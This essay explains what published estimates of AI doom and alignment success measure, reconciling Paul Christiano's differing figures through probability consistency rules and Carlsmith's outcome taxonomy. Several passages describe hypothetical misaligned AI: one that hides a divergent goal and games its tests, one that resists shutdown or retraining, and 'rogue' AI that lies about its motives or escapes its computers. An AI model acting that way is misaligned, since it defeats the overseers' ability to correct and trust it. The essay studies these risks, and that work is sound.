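# What different estimates of AI alignment success measure, and why they seem to conflict

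## What an estimate of alignment success measures

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals fit what people want from them. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will solve it before AI becomes powerful enough for failure to be disastrous, and many have expressed their view as a percentage. Each estimate is a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, since nobody can count how often civilizations have built advanced AI and survived. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* catalogues such figures, and many of the people in it warn that their estimate is quick and rough or changes from day to day.

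Published estimates run from near zero to near certainty, and even those attributed to one person can look inconsistent. Paul Christiano led language-model alignment work at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) lists Christiano's estimate of the danger as 10–20%. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in March 2025) gives it as about 50%, and Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (August 2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives 46%. Both later works call the number his p(doom), the informal name for someone's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI.

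Christiano's statements that match the three numbers all date from 2022 and the spring of 2023, and they concern different events. The lists are therefore not evidence that he grew far more pessimistic after 2023, even though reading them in order of date gives that impression.

### What alignment is, and what failure could mean

People use "alignment" to mean goals that differ greatly in ambition. Intent alignment means that an AI is trying to do what the people it works for want it to do. Complete alignment is a much stronger condition, in which the AI fully shares the values its makers would hold after ideal reflection. Growiec and Prettner use the word for AI whose goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. They distinguish this from the everyday sense, in which a company "aligns" a chatbot by training it to give fewer unwanted answers.

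Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some outputs over others, and its tendencies result from that training rather than from goals written into its code. Grey and Segerie describe a harmless early failure. While training the language model GPT-2, OpenAI staff accidentally changed a plus to a minus in the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The staff were asleep and found out when training had finished.

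A more capable system might hide the fault. Alexander imagines an AI trained to bake cake that ends up wanting something slightly different, a particular arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this goal to 94%, and some useless crystal satisfies it to 99.9%. The AI understands that people would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it keeps baking excellent cake and does well on every test while it waits for an opportunity.

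Growiec and Prettner argue that this would be a catastrophe and not just a bad product. They argue that almost any open-ended goal gives an AI reasons to keep itself running, protect the goal from change and acquire resources. Companies and governments also have reasons to hand over decisions, because a competitor that waits for human approval falls behind. In their view, once AI systems held the important decisions, they would not let anyone switch them off or reprogram them, so people would have to get the goals right on the first try. Alexander is less pessimistic, at about 33%, because he expects several generations of weaker, roughly cooperative AI to arrive first and help with the problem. He worries, though, that some of these helpers could be crystal-loving cake-bakers themselves.

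Three terms for the bad outcomes recur in the estimates, and they overlap without coinciding:

- Loss of control, or AI takeover: AI systems acting against their makers' and users' intentions end up as the dominant actors, with humans sidelined or dead.
- Extinction: the death of all humans. Some estimates use a looser cut-off, such as the death of most people.
- Existential catastrophe: extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential with survivors.

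A takeover can leave people alive, and extinction can happen without one, for instance if people use AI to design a pathogen. Whether two people disagree can also depend on which term they use. In the comments under his *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 80%, and Christiano put it at about 40% this century. Hubinger then added that roughly four fifths of his 80% covered futures in which some people survive, while Christiano had assigned about half of his 40% to extinction. Hubinger noted that they both put the chance of extinction at around 20%.

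### Where Christiano's three numbers come from

The 10–20% in Alexander's list matches a range Christiano gave in the same comment thread for the risk from misalignment before AI systems are "in the driver's seat", that is, while humans are still running things. Alexander printed it under a sentence about the risk of human extinction. Christiano's extinction figure was at the top of the same range, so the mismatch happens to make little difference to the number. Alexander did note that one entry, the 50% from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, answered "a somewhat related question", but he added no such note to Christiano's.

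The figure of about 50% goes back to an interview with Christiano on the podcast *Bankless* in the spring of 2023, which Noor Al-Sibai quotes in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also said that "overall" one might get up to a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The campaign group PauseAI includes him in its much-cited *List of p(doom) values*, and in one version it adds that cumulative risks go to 50% at human-level AI. Growiec and Prettner cite this list for their "about 50%", after explaining that p(doom) typically means human extinction within the 21st century. Christiano's figure for an unspecified "doom", counted from whenever human-level AI appears, is thus presented as a figure for extinction by 2100.

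The 46% is the probability Christiano gave in April 2023 that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. AI takeover accounts for less than half of it, and the rest includes war and lasting mistakes during a period of very fast change. Grey and Segerie print the number directly after a survey average of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. They warn that time frames differ between experts and that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe, but their list doesn't show which meaning applies to each name.

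So the "50/50" and the 46% probably express the same belief, which Christiano first stated loosely in speech and later wrote down more carefully. The 10–20% covers only part of what they cover, so someone can hold all three estimates without contradiction.

Estimates quickly lose their definitions when people repeat them. The podcast's own announcement, David Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, described Christiano's estimate for takeover with many or most people dead as one for misalignment leading to a "catastrophic outcome". AI Impacts records another Christiano figure, 10% from 2019, which measures how much worse the future is, in expectation, because of failures to align AI, rather than the probability of a disaster. The figure would be 10% if there were a 10% chance of losing everything, but also if the future were certain to be a tenth worse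 than it could have been.

### The four things an estimate must fix

A probability has a definite meaning only when its author has specified four things. The *outcome* is the event being predicted, and the *scope* is whose AI systems count. The *window* is the deadline or period for the event, and the *condition* is what the author assumes to be true.

Flooding makes a plain example. Suppose a house by a river has a 1% chance of flooding in any given year.

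- Change the window to thirty years and the chance of at least one flood is about 26%, if each year is independent of the others.
- Change the outcome from water in the cellar to the collapse of the house and the yearly figure might drop to a tenth of a percent.
- Change the scope from this house to any house on the street and the figure goes up, because some of the neighbors live lower down.
- Add the condition that the dam upstream has burst, and it is close to 100%.

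A resident could give any of these numbers, quite honestly, when a neighbor asks how likely a flood is.

AI estimates change in the same way. The AI Impacts catalogue lists two 2020 estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity failing to survive and stay in control of its own future if someone creates an intelligence greater than ours this century. The outcomes are worded slightly differently, but the main difference is that the 20% excludes futures in which nobody builds such an intelligence.

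The amount of safety work an estimate assumes can affect it even more. In a 2019 conversation, the researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. Readers who saw these numbers without the assumptions could mistake them for the views of a pessimist, a moderate and an optimist.

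### Reading success off p(doom)

Few people publish a probability that alignment will succeed, so readers often subtract someone's p(doom) from 100%, turning a p(doom) of 20% into an 80% chance of success. The result is the probability that the named disaster does not happen. Treating it as the probability of alignment success assumes that only alignment could prevent the disaster and that the disaster cannot happen if alignment succeeds.

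Growiec and Prettner supply the means to check the first assumption. They break p(doom) into four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives within the window, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people;
- p₂, that such AI takes over the key decisions, if it arrives;
- p₃, that its goals are misaligned, if it takes over;
- p₄, that its goals start out well aligned but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

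Doom follows if the AI in charge has bad goals from the start, or has good goals that later go wrong and stay wrong:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is one half, the formula gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Of the remaining 81%, 50 percentage points are futures without transformative AI, 25 are futures in which it arrives and humans keep making the decisions, and only about 6 are futures in which AI takes charge and its goals are, and stay, good for people.

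The paper contains other scenarios with a similar p(doom). The results below come from multiplying the probabilities along the branches of the tree. Growiec and Prettner made up those probabilities as illustrations, so the results aren't evidence of anyone's real views.

| Scenario label | p(doom) | No transformative AI | AI arrives, no takeover | AI in charge and aligned for good | Chance of lasting alignment if AI takes charge |
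|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 35% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 81% |

Subtracting the chance of a takeover from 100% would give all three scenarios an 80–85% chance of success. But the chances that alignment holds once AI is making the decisions are 25%, 35% and 81%. The model also doesn't show whether AI is aligned in the futures without a takeover. The AI there might be well aligned, or people might have kept it under tight control.

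Real estimates have the same structure. PauseAI notes beside the entry for its founder, Joep Meindertsma, that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". He hopes people will stop in time, but he isn't predicting that they will solve alignment.

The second assumption fails too. In an older breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, which AI Impacts reproduces, AI risk by 2100 comes to about 25%. Seven of those 25 points are futures in which very capable AI is broadly aligned with human values but an existential catastrophe happens anyway, through the abuse of animals or digital minds. The remaining 75% includes 22 points for futures in which nobody develops very capable AI this century. The futures Wildeford labels as aligned therefore add up to 60%, whereas subtracting AI risk from 100% gives 75%.

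People also make this mistake in reverse. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, and PauseAI listed the remark as a p(doom), which is valid only if every outcome that isn't good counts as doom.

### Whether to drop the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that people who worry about AI should give up the term. He thinks it hurts their attempts to persuade, because most listeners find explicit probabilities odd and the term has become a badge of one subculture. His main complaint is that nobody knows which event it refers to. People use p(doom) for the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after the arrival of AI with human-level general ability, or soon after superintelligence (AI far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task). King says there are about ten more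 meanings, and cites the podcaster Lex Fridman as using the term for AI killing us at any point in the future. The chances of these events depend on different questions, such as whether today's kind of language model can reach general intelligence at all, or how hard it is to align a superintelligence, so two people can argue at length without realizing that they are discussing different events.

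Published definitions support his point. For PauseAI, doom can include a large part of the population dying from an AI-made biological weapon. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". Growiec and Prettner start with extinction and later count permanent disempowerment as well. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) set Hinton's 10–20% estimate for extinction beside a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly".

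Defenders of the term reply that people can simply say what they mean by it when they ask or answer the question. They add that even a vague number is useful, because it separates someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a thousand from someone who thinks it is one in two. This seems right for two careful people talking to each other, but it is less convincing for people who do not notice that the term needs defining. A commenter under King's post gives an invented example. Alice has a p(doom) of 90%, by which she means the chance that humans will lose power. Bob says his is 5%, but he means the chance that humans will die out. Alice leaves believing that Bob is an optimist, although he thinks it 95% likely that humans will lose power.

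Christiano's case shows a further weakness in the reply, because he did mostly say what he meant. He gave an outcome and a period in both the 2022 comment and the April 2023 text, and in the podcast only the "50/50" was loose. Other people dropped the definitions when they copied his numbers into lists. Lists therefore need to include the definition with each number, as AI Impacts does in a column headed "What is Estimated?". An entry in that column can still be incomplete. Wildeford's 2023 entry, at 22%, reads "X-risk, including several scenarios", which omits the period and the condition.

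## When two probability estimates contradict each other

Once two people have stated their outcome, scope, window and condition, anyone can check whether their estimates conflict. Suppose Ruth gives a 30% chance that AI takes over this century, and Tom gives a 10% chance that most humans die this century. The numbers differ by a factor of three, but one person could believe both without contradiction. Estimates contradict each other only if no single assignment of probabilities to possible futures yields all of them.

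A possible future here is a complete set of answers to the questions the estimates are about. Ruth's and Tom's estimates are about two yes-or-no questions, so there are four possible futures: takeover with mass death, takeover alone, mass death alone, and neither. An assignment gives each future a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The chance of a takeover is the sum of the probabilities of the two futures that include one.

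We can imagine a hat holding 100 slips of paper, each describing one future and equally likely to be drawn. Ruth's estimate requires "takeover" on 30 slips, and Tom's requires "most humans die" on 10. One way to satisfy both is to write both outcomes on 10 slips, write only "takeover" on 20 and leave 70 blank. Since one such arrangement is enough to show that the estimates are compatible, Ruth and Tom do not contradict each other.

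### Why this is the right test

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti justified the test in 1931 by asking what would happen to someone who had to bet on their own estimates. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) presents the argument with a bookmaker who posts a price for bets on each event and must buy or sell at that price.

Suppose each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The bookmaker posts 30 cents for "AI takes over" and 40 cents for "AI takes over and most humans die". A customer buys the takeover ticket for 30 cents and sells the bookmaker the other ticket for 40 cents, which leaves her 10 cents ahead.

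- If there is no takeover, neither ticket pays and she keeps the 10 cents.
- If a takeover kills most humans, she collects a dollar, pays out a dollar and keeps the 10 cents.
- If a takeover leaves most humans alive, she collects a dollar, owes nothing and ends up with $1.10.

The customer makes money in every possible future. De Finetti proved that a customer can guarantee such a gain exactly when no assignment of probabilities to the possible futures produces all the posted prices.

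The theorem is about one bookmaker, but the same reasoning applies to two people. If Ruth posts the 30 cents and Tom posts the 40, a third person can buy from Ruth, sell to Tom and be certain of a profit. Ruth and Tom may each be consistent on their own, but nobody can consistently adopt both of their estimates.

Mundici also proves what de Finetti called the fundamental theorem of probability: given a consistent list of estimates, the possible probabilities of another event form a single interval. One practical way to run the test is therefore to work out the interval that one person's estimates allow for the event the other person estimated, then check whether the other person's estimate is inside it. If Ruth gives takeover a 30% chance, the probability of a takeover that kills most humans can be anywhere from 0 to 30%, so an estimate of 40% from Tom would contradict hers and 5% would not.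 For mass death from any cause, the interval is 0 to 100%, so no estimate from Tom could contradict hers.

Two people can disagree sharply even if their estimates pass the test. Ruth may privately think that nearly every takeover would kill most people, and put the probability of that outcome at 29%. Tom's 5% would then be far from her estimate, but nobody could discover this from the 30% alone without asking her.

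### Three rules for short lists

In 1854 George Boole posed the problem of finding an event's probability from the probabilities of related events. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) traces the problem's later history. In 1965 Theodore Hailperin showed how to solve it by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints permits. This becomes difficult with many events because the number of possible futures doubles with each one. Ten events give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Checking a long list of probabilities for consistency is NP-hard, so a method that is fast for every long list very probably doesn't exist. But researchers who estimate AI risk usually publish only a handful of numbers, and three rules are enough to find most contradictions in a list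 that short.

Every future in which all humans die is an existential catastrophe, so extinction can't be more probable than existential catastrophe. But an existential catastrophe can also leave survivors, so a low estimate for extinction is compatible with a high one for existential catastrophe. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* discusses the confusion that results when people make claims about extinction, doom and existential risk without distinguishing the terms.

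Giving one outcome a higher probability than another is a contradiction only if the first outcome always involves the second. Christiano has noted that a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values may not be objectively terrible, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average. Someone who thinks some takeovers would turn out well can consistently give takeover 40% and existential catastrophe 25%.

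**The overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones.** For any two events A and B,

P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will be created this century. She thinks human extinction this century is 30% likely if that happens and 2% likely if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of extinction has to be 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 16%. She could truthfully answer either "30%" or "16%" when someone asks for her p(doom). King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* includes both kinds of number in its list of the term's meanings.

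The formula also gives a range when part of the information is missing. If Ruth had told Tom only the 50% and the 30%, he would know that her overall estimate was at least 15%, because the futures with superintelligence alone contribute that much. It could be as high as 65% if she thought extinction was certain without superintelligence. Her two numbers are therefore compatible with an overall estimate of 40% from Tom, but not with one of 10%.

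**The chance that two events both happen has a floor and a ceiling.** These are the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* (2015) explains that these bounds hold even if we know nothing about whether the events are correlated. Suppose that 80 of the 100 slips have "superintelligence" on them and 60 have "humans lose control of their future". Only 20 slips lack "superintelligence", so at least 40 of the 60 must have both. At most 60 slips can have both, so the probability of both events is between 40% and 60%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 48%, which is within that range but is correct only if the events are independent. They almost certainly aren't, because superintelligence is one of the main ways people expect to lose control.

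Boole credited the floor to Augustus De Morgan, who gave the example that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. The chance that at least one of two events happens also has limits: it is no lower than the larger of the two probabilities and no higher than their sum, or 100% if the sum is greater. Boole found these limits, and Fréchet proved that nobody can narrow them without further information.

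### One list, five chances of success

Christiano's April 2023 estimates illustrate these rules well because he published several at once and explained how they fit together. He wrote them after some people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. They record his views at that time, and he gave newer estimates in 2026.

His ten-year window starts when people build "powerful" AI, and he used "most humans" to mean more than half.

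- AI takeover: 22%. Of this, 15% is takeover by systems that humans build. The other 7% is takeover further down the line, by smarter systems that AI builds.
- Most humans die within the ten years: 20%. Of this, 11% is death through an AI takeover and 9% is death from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.
- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the ten years: 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without takeover, and 15% for other mistakes in a period of rapid change, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

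From the 22% and the 20% alone, a reader could infer only that the chance of a takeover, mass death or both is between 22% and 42%. The 11% removes the uncertainty. It is the overlap of the two events, so the chance of at least one of them is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%, and the remaining 15 points bring the total to 46%. The estimates are consistent, since the following assignment yields all three headline figures:

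| Kind of future | Slips out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11 |
| AI takeover, and most humans live through the ten years | 11 |
| No takeover, but most humans die within ten years | 9 |
| No takeover or mass death, but irreversible damage of another kind | 15 |
| None of these | 54 |

Someone who wants Christiano's probability of "success" could subtract a probability of failure from 100%, but they would have to choose among at least five failures.

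| What has to be avoided | "Success" | Irreversibly damaged futures that count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible damage of any kind within ten years | 54% | 0 of 46 |
| AI takeover | 78% | 24 of 46 |
| Death of most humans within ten years | 80% | 26 of 46 |
| Takeover by systems that humans build | 85% | 31 of 46 |
| Takeover that kills most humans within ten years | 89% | 35 of 46 |

All five numbers in the table reflect the same beliefs, but Christiano can seem worried or fairly relaxed depending on which one is quoted. The 89% is so high because it counts as successes the futures in which AI takes over and most people live, and also those in which people use new technology to destroy themselves. Christiano said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems was really related to his day job. The corresponding 85% is therefore probably the closest of the five to his professional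 judgment about alignment, although it is still only the probability of avoiding one consequence of misaligned AI.

The rules can also expose a misquotation. Suppose an article reported that Christiano saw a 15% chance of human-built AI taking over and killing most people within the ten years. He gave no estimate for that combination, but his other numbers limit what it could be. Of the 22 takeover slips, 15 involve systems that humans built and 11 involve the death of most people. At least 15 + 11 − 22 = 4 slips must involve both, and at most 11 can. The figure must therefore be between 4% and 11%, so the article would be wrong. The 10–20% from the podcast, which Al-Sibai reported, is consistent with the 11% in the list, since both concern deadly takeovers by any AI.

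### Windows and loose numbers

One reader pointed out that Christiano's 11% and 22% cover different periods. The 11% is part of the 20%, so it includes only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, whereas he set no such limit on the takeovers. Dividing 11% by 22% therefore gives only the minimum chance, one half, that a takeover would kill most people, because some takeovers could kill most people later. If the chance of that were 3%, the reader calculated, the answer would be 14/22, or about 64%. For this reason, the table above describes people as living "through the ten years" and doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards.

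The 46% has a similar mismatch, because it is a ten-year figure but includes takeovers "further down the line". When another reader asked about the ten-year window, Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability was within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. If two of the 22 percentage points of takeover probability belonged to later takeovers, the ten-year total would drop from 46% to 44%.

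By his own account, a change of that size means nothing. He asked people to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. A reader suggested reporting his average and usual range instead of that day's number.

Ranges would also suit the consistency test. Two people's estimates would then contradict each other only if no combination of numbers from their ranges passes the test. This makes the test less strict, which is appropriate because a difference as small as that between 46% and 50% shouldn't count as a contradiction when one person's estimate can change by more than that from one day to the next.

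Some disagreements are large enough to remain when both estimates are about the same event. One reader of the list put the probability of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, and had assumed that Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. It was 46%, which made the gap much smaller than the reader had thought, but still at least 34 points. The reader's estimate was also well outside the range of Christiano's own answers. The two estimates really do contradict each other, but the two people could see by how much only after they had agreed on the event.

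### What people do about the risk

Christiano's published numbers are unconditional ("all-things-considered," in his words), so they take into account that people will try to prevent a disaster. In the comments he also estimated the chance of takeover if nobody tried to prevent it. He first compared that estimate, about 50%, with his 22% for all takeovers. He then corrected himself and compared it with his 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, because the 50% covered only those takeovers.

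A reader who saw only "50%" and "15%" might think that he had changed his mind. The weighted-average rule shows how the numbers fit. Let q be the chance that nobody makes any effort, and r the chance of takeover if people do make one:

15% = 50% × q + r × (1 − q)

If q is 5%, then r is about 13%. If q is 30%, r must be zero, and if q is any larger, no value of r works. The two estimates would therefore contradict each other only if Christiano thought it more than 30% likely that nobody would try to prevent a takeover, and he plainly expected people to try. He added that if the lack of effort continued indefinitely, eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. That estimate covers a different time period and assumes a different condition.

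He also called the term "no effort" seriously ambiguous. A company that wants to sell a useful product will fix some alignment problems just to make it work, and it is unclear whether this counts as an effort to avoid takeover. Voluntary measures by companies are also hard to separate from government regulation.

"If nobody tries" can also express two different questions. The first is what one should believe after learning that nobody had tried, which is a conditional probability. Learning this would be evidence about the world. For example, early AI systems might have turned out so harmless that nobody saw the need. The second question is what would happen if everyone stopped trying while the rest of the world stayed as it is, and the answer may well be a higher number. The formula above applies only to the conditional probability. Christiano seems to have had something closer to the second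 question in mind, though he said it might not be fully coherent.

One dispute in the same discussion was smaller than it looked. A commenter put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if AI governance was nonexistent or mostly ineffective. Christiano contrasted this with his 50% and said it pointed to a real disagreement. The commenter then explained that they had meant a different condition, in which whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient for the risk they actually faced.

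If alignment is hard in 50 of 100 futures where nobody makes an effort, and AI takes over in those 50 but not in the 50 where alignment is easy, the chance of takeover without effort is 50%. The commenter's condition excludes the easy cases, because doing nothing was sufficient in them, and keeps only the 50 hard ones, where takeover is certain. Both people could be describing the same 100 futures, and an estimate of 95% or more under the commenter's condition is close to true by definition.

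They did disagree about the share of cases in which alignment is hard, which neither the 50% nor the 95% isolates. The commenter was confident that superintelligence would be dramatically harder to align than to build, and that a small team might eventually build it in secret. Christiano said he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be and had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. When asked how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher left the field, he answered that his estimates had little to do with current research and mostly reflected uncertainty about how hard the problem is. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes this pattern, in which shifting between meanings creates false disagreement that then hides the true disagreement.

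Equal estimates can mislead in the same way. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, objects to people trading single numbers. He asks instead for "action-conditional doom", the chance of disaster if people take a particular action. Two people might both put the overall chance of disaster at 50%. One thinks that disaster is certain unless governments halt AI development, that a halt would prevent it, and that a halt is as likely as not. The other thinks a halt would make no difference. They would vote in opposite ways on a halt even though they agree on the overall probability. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

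Conditional estimates can change which of two people seems more worried. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% on the podcast *Doom Debates*, and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. This implies that if doom happens, the chance that it takes the form of extinction by 2050 is at least 9/12, or 75%. A reader compared this with Christiano's list, where mass death within ten years makes up 20 of the 46 points, or 43%. Buterin's overall estimate was much lower, but his view of what doom would look like was grimmer. The comparison is only rough, because Buterin's window ends in 2050 and Christiano's ends ten years after powerful AI arrives. If such AI arrived in 2030, mass death in 2045 would be too late to count toward Christiano's 20%, but extinction that year would count toward Buterin's 9%.

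### Futures that are neither doom nor success

Subtracting p(doom) from 100% gives the probability of a good future only if every future is either doom or good. A reader of Christiano's estimates challenged that assumption with the example of a dictator whom AI keeps alive and in power for a thousand years. That future is hardly good, but it isn't irreversible, since the dictatorship might end and humanity might then do very well. Under Christiano's definitions, it belongs among the 54 futures without irreversible damage. Someone who accepted his table and thought 5 of those 54 were like this could give a good future a probability of at most 49%.

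The AI researcher Richard Ngo left much more room between the two. Replying to Christiano with a deliberately basic sketch of his views, he gave a 33% chance that events wouldn't fit any of his categories very well. He called this Knightian uncertainty, an economics term for uncertainty that can't be reduced to known odds. For the rest, he gave a 10% chance that people would misuse AI with existentially bad results. He also thought that if either "solve alignment" or "take over the world" happened, there was a 60% chance that alignment would come first and a 40% chance that takeover would.

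Ngo marked 33% with question marks. The other 67% consists of 24% for takeover, about 7% for misuse, and 36% for "fine", in which alignment comes first. Takeover and misuse together make up his 31% for doom. Subtracting that 31% from 100% would give a 69% chance of success, nearly twice the 36% he gave for things being fine.

The extra 33 percentage points cover futures that Ngo had declined to classify. Some of his readers preferred to call this "model error", because he had put a number on it as he would on any other uncertainty. Each of those futures will either count as a disaster or not once someone defines the term exactly. Ngo's chance of doom would stay at 31% if none of them counted and rise to 64% if all of them did.

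Christiano's 46% is inside that interval, so his total does not contradict Ngo's. Their takeover estimates are also close, 22% for Christiano and 24% for Ngo, which Ngo took mainly as a sign of how uninformative such numbers are. They differ on disasters that don't involve a takeover, to which Christiano gave 24 percentage points and Ngo only 7. The unclassified futures could account for that difference too, so the numbers alone don't establish a disagreement. But Ngo wrote that he was more skeptical than Christiano of existential catastrophe without a takeover, because he thinks the world is robust and that derailing it would take active effort.

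## Avoiding catastrophe and solving alignment in full

Many outcomes lie between disaster and a complete solution to alignment, and an estimate of "success" may or may not include them. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (February 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts these outcomes by two goals, Safety and Benefits.

He uses "safety" narrowly to mean avoiding a loss of control. He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or trying to escape from the computers it runs on. People could lose control even if rogue AIs had different goals and fought each other, as long as those AIs together held all the power.

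Benefits means having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty, whether or not anyone uses that access. People who could cure cancer with AI have achieved Benefits even if they choose not to do it, and a dictatorship with that access has achieved Benefits even if it uses its AI mostly for harm.

### Five ways not to fail

Carlsmith then asks whether anyone has built superintelligent agents, meaning systems that make and carry out long-term plans, and how much benefit people can safely get from them. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build such agents. They *handle* it if they build them but can use them safely only for some tasks or under tight restrictions. They *solve* it if they can safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities. Avoiding and handling each have two versions, depending on whether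 people get the benefits another way.

| Outcome | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Are the main benefits available? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided, at a cost | No | No | Governments ban the agents, and cures that AI could have found in years take generations |
| Avoided, with benefits | No | Yes | Many fast AI systems, each only slightly better than a human expert, do the medical research |
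| Handled, at a cost | Yes | No | A company keeps its agent in a sealed facility and dares to use it only for mathematics |
| Handled, with benefits | Yes | Yes | The sealed agent does mathematics, and weaker systems do the medical research |
| Solved | Yes | Yes | People can ask the agent itself for a cure, and it does its best without going rogue |

Carlsmith calls the two outcomes without benefits "costly non-failure" and the other three "victory". He hopes for victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

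None of the five counts as failure, because only a loss of control does. Carlsmith sees the core of the alignment problem as the fact that pursuing the benefits of superintelligence can lead to a loss of control. People who give up those benefits lose a great deal, but they escape that danger. They can also change their minds later, which people who have lost control to rogue AIs probably can't do. Costly non-failure may be hard to sustain, though. The benefit Carlsmith cares about most is superintelligent help with the transition to advanced AI, including help with making the next generation of systems safe. Without that help, staying safe might be harder.

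All five rows of the table therefore count as "not failed", but only the last counts as "solved". When Carlsmith wrote the essay, humanity was in the first row, having neither failed at alignment nor solved it. So the estimated chance of not failing can be far higher than the estimated chance of solving the problem.

Some outcomes that don't count as loss of control in Carlsmith's sense are also very bad. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI does so, its makers haven't lost control, because it did what they intended. The same is true if people voluntarily hand over their institutions to AI systems that never go rogue, however badly those systems run them.

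His definition of "solved" is also weaker than it sounds. It doesn't require safety to last, or other developers to achieve it too. It covers what people can safely get AI agents to do and doesn't specify the agents' motives, so an agent that behaves well partly because it has no good opportunity to misbehave could meet the definition without being intent-aligned. Carlsmith still expects motives to matter a great deal in practice, and *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sketches a way to control them. The approach starts with getting an AI to follow instructions in situations where going rogue couldn't succeed, and aims for an AI that also behaves well when going rogue could succeed.

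### Stricter standards

An AI can count as superintelligent in Carlsmith's sense without being as powerful as possible. "Safety at all scales" requires that people also be able to safely build and use the most powerful AI agents that any technology allows. Some people use a stricter version, which requires the same safety techniques to work at every level of capability. When researchers talk about a "scalable" solution to alignment, they sometimes mean one that meets one of these standards, and sometimes only a method that keeps working beyond roughly human-level AI, up to systems that just count as superintelligent. Anyone estimating the chance of finding a "scalable" solution needs to specify which meaning they are using.

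Carlsmith doesn't think people need to meet this standard now. Once they have help from a safe superintelligent AI, they can use it to work out whether to build anything more powerful. The AI might report that it can't find a safe way to continue. That would be bad news, but humans working alone would hardly have done better.

Complete alignment is a different kind of standard because it concerns how closely an AI's values match those its makers would hold after ideal reflection. The makers could build an AI that aims at whatever they would conclude after such reflection, without having to write those values down. This idea is known as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

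Safety at all scales and complete alignment, as Carlsmith defines them, both require more than avoiding a loss of control. Someone could therefore consistently put the chance of complete alignment at 5% and the chance of avoiding a loss of control at 90%, unless they also believed that only complete alignment can prevent a loss of control.

### The argument that only complete alignment will do

There is a well-known argument for that belief. It concerns a superintelligent AI with long-term goals, and it has three main premises.

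1. **Nobody can contain the AI's pursuit of its goals.** It finds ways around any external limits on what it can do. Built-in rules such as "don't lie" fail too, because it finds actions that satisfy the wording of the rule and defeat its purpose.
2. **Nobody can correct the AI or switch it off.** It is more likely to achieve its goals if it continues to exist and keeps those goals, so it has a reason to resist both.
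3. **The AI's values have to be exactly right.** If they are slightly wrong, the future it creates will have almost no value. This is the claim of value fragility. A common illustration is an AI that shares every human value except the desire for variety, and fills the universe with endless repetitions of one excellent experience.

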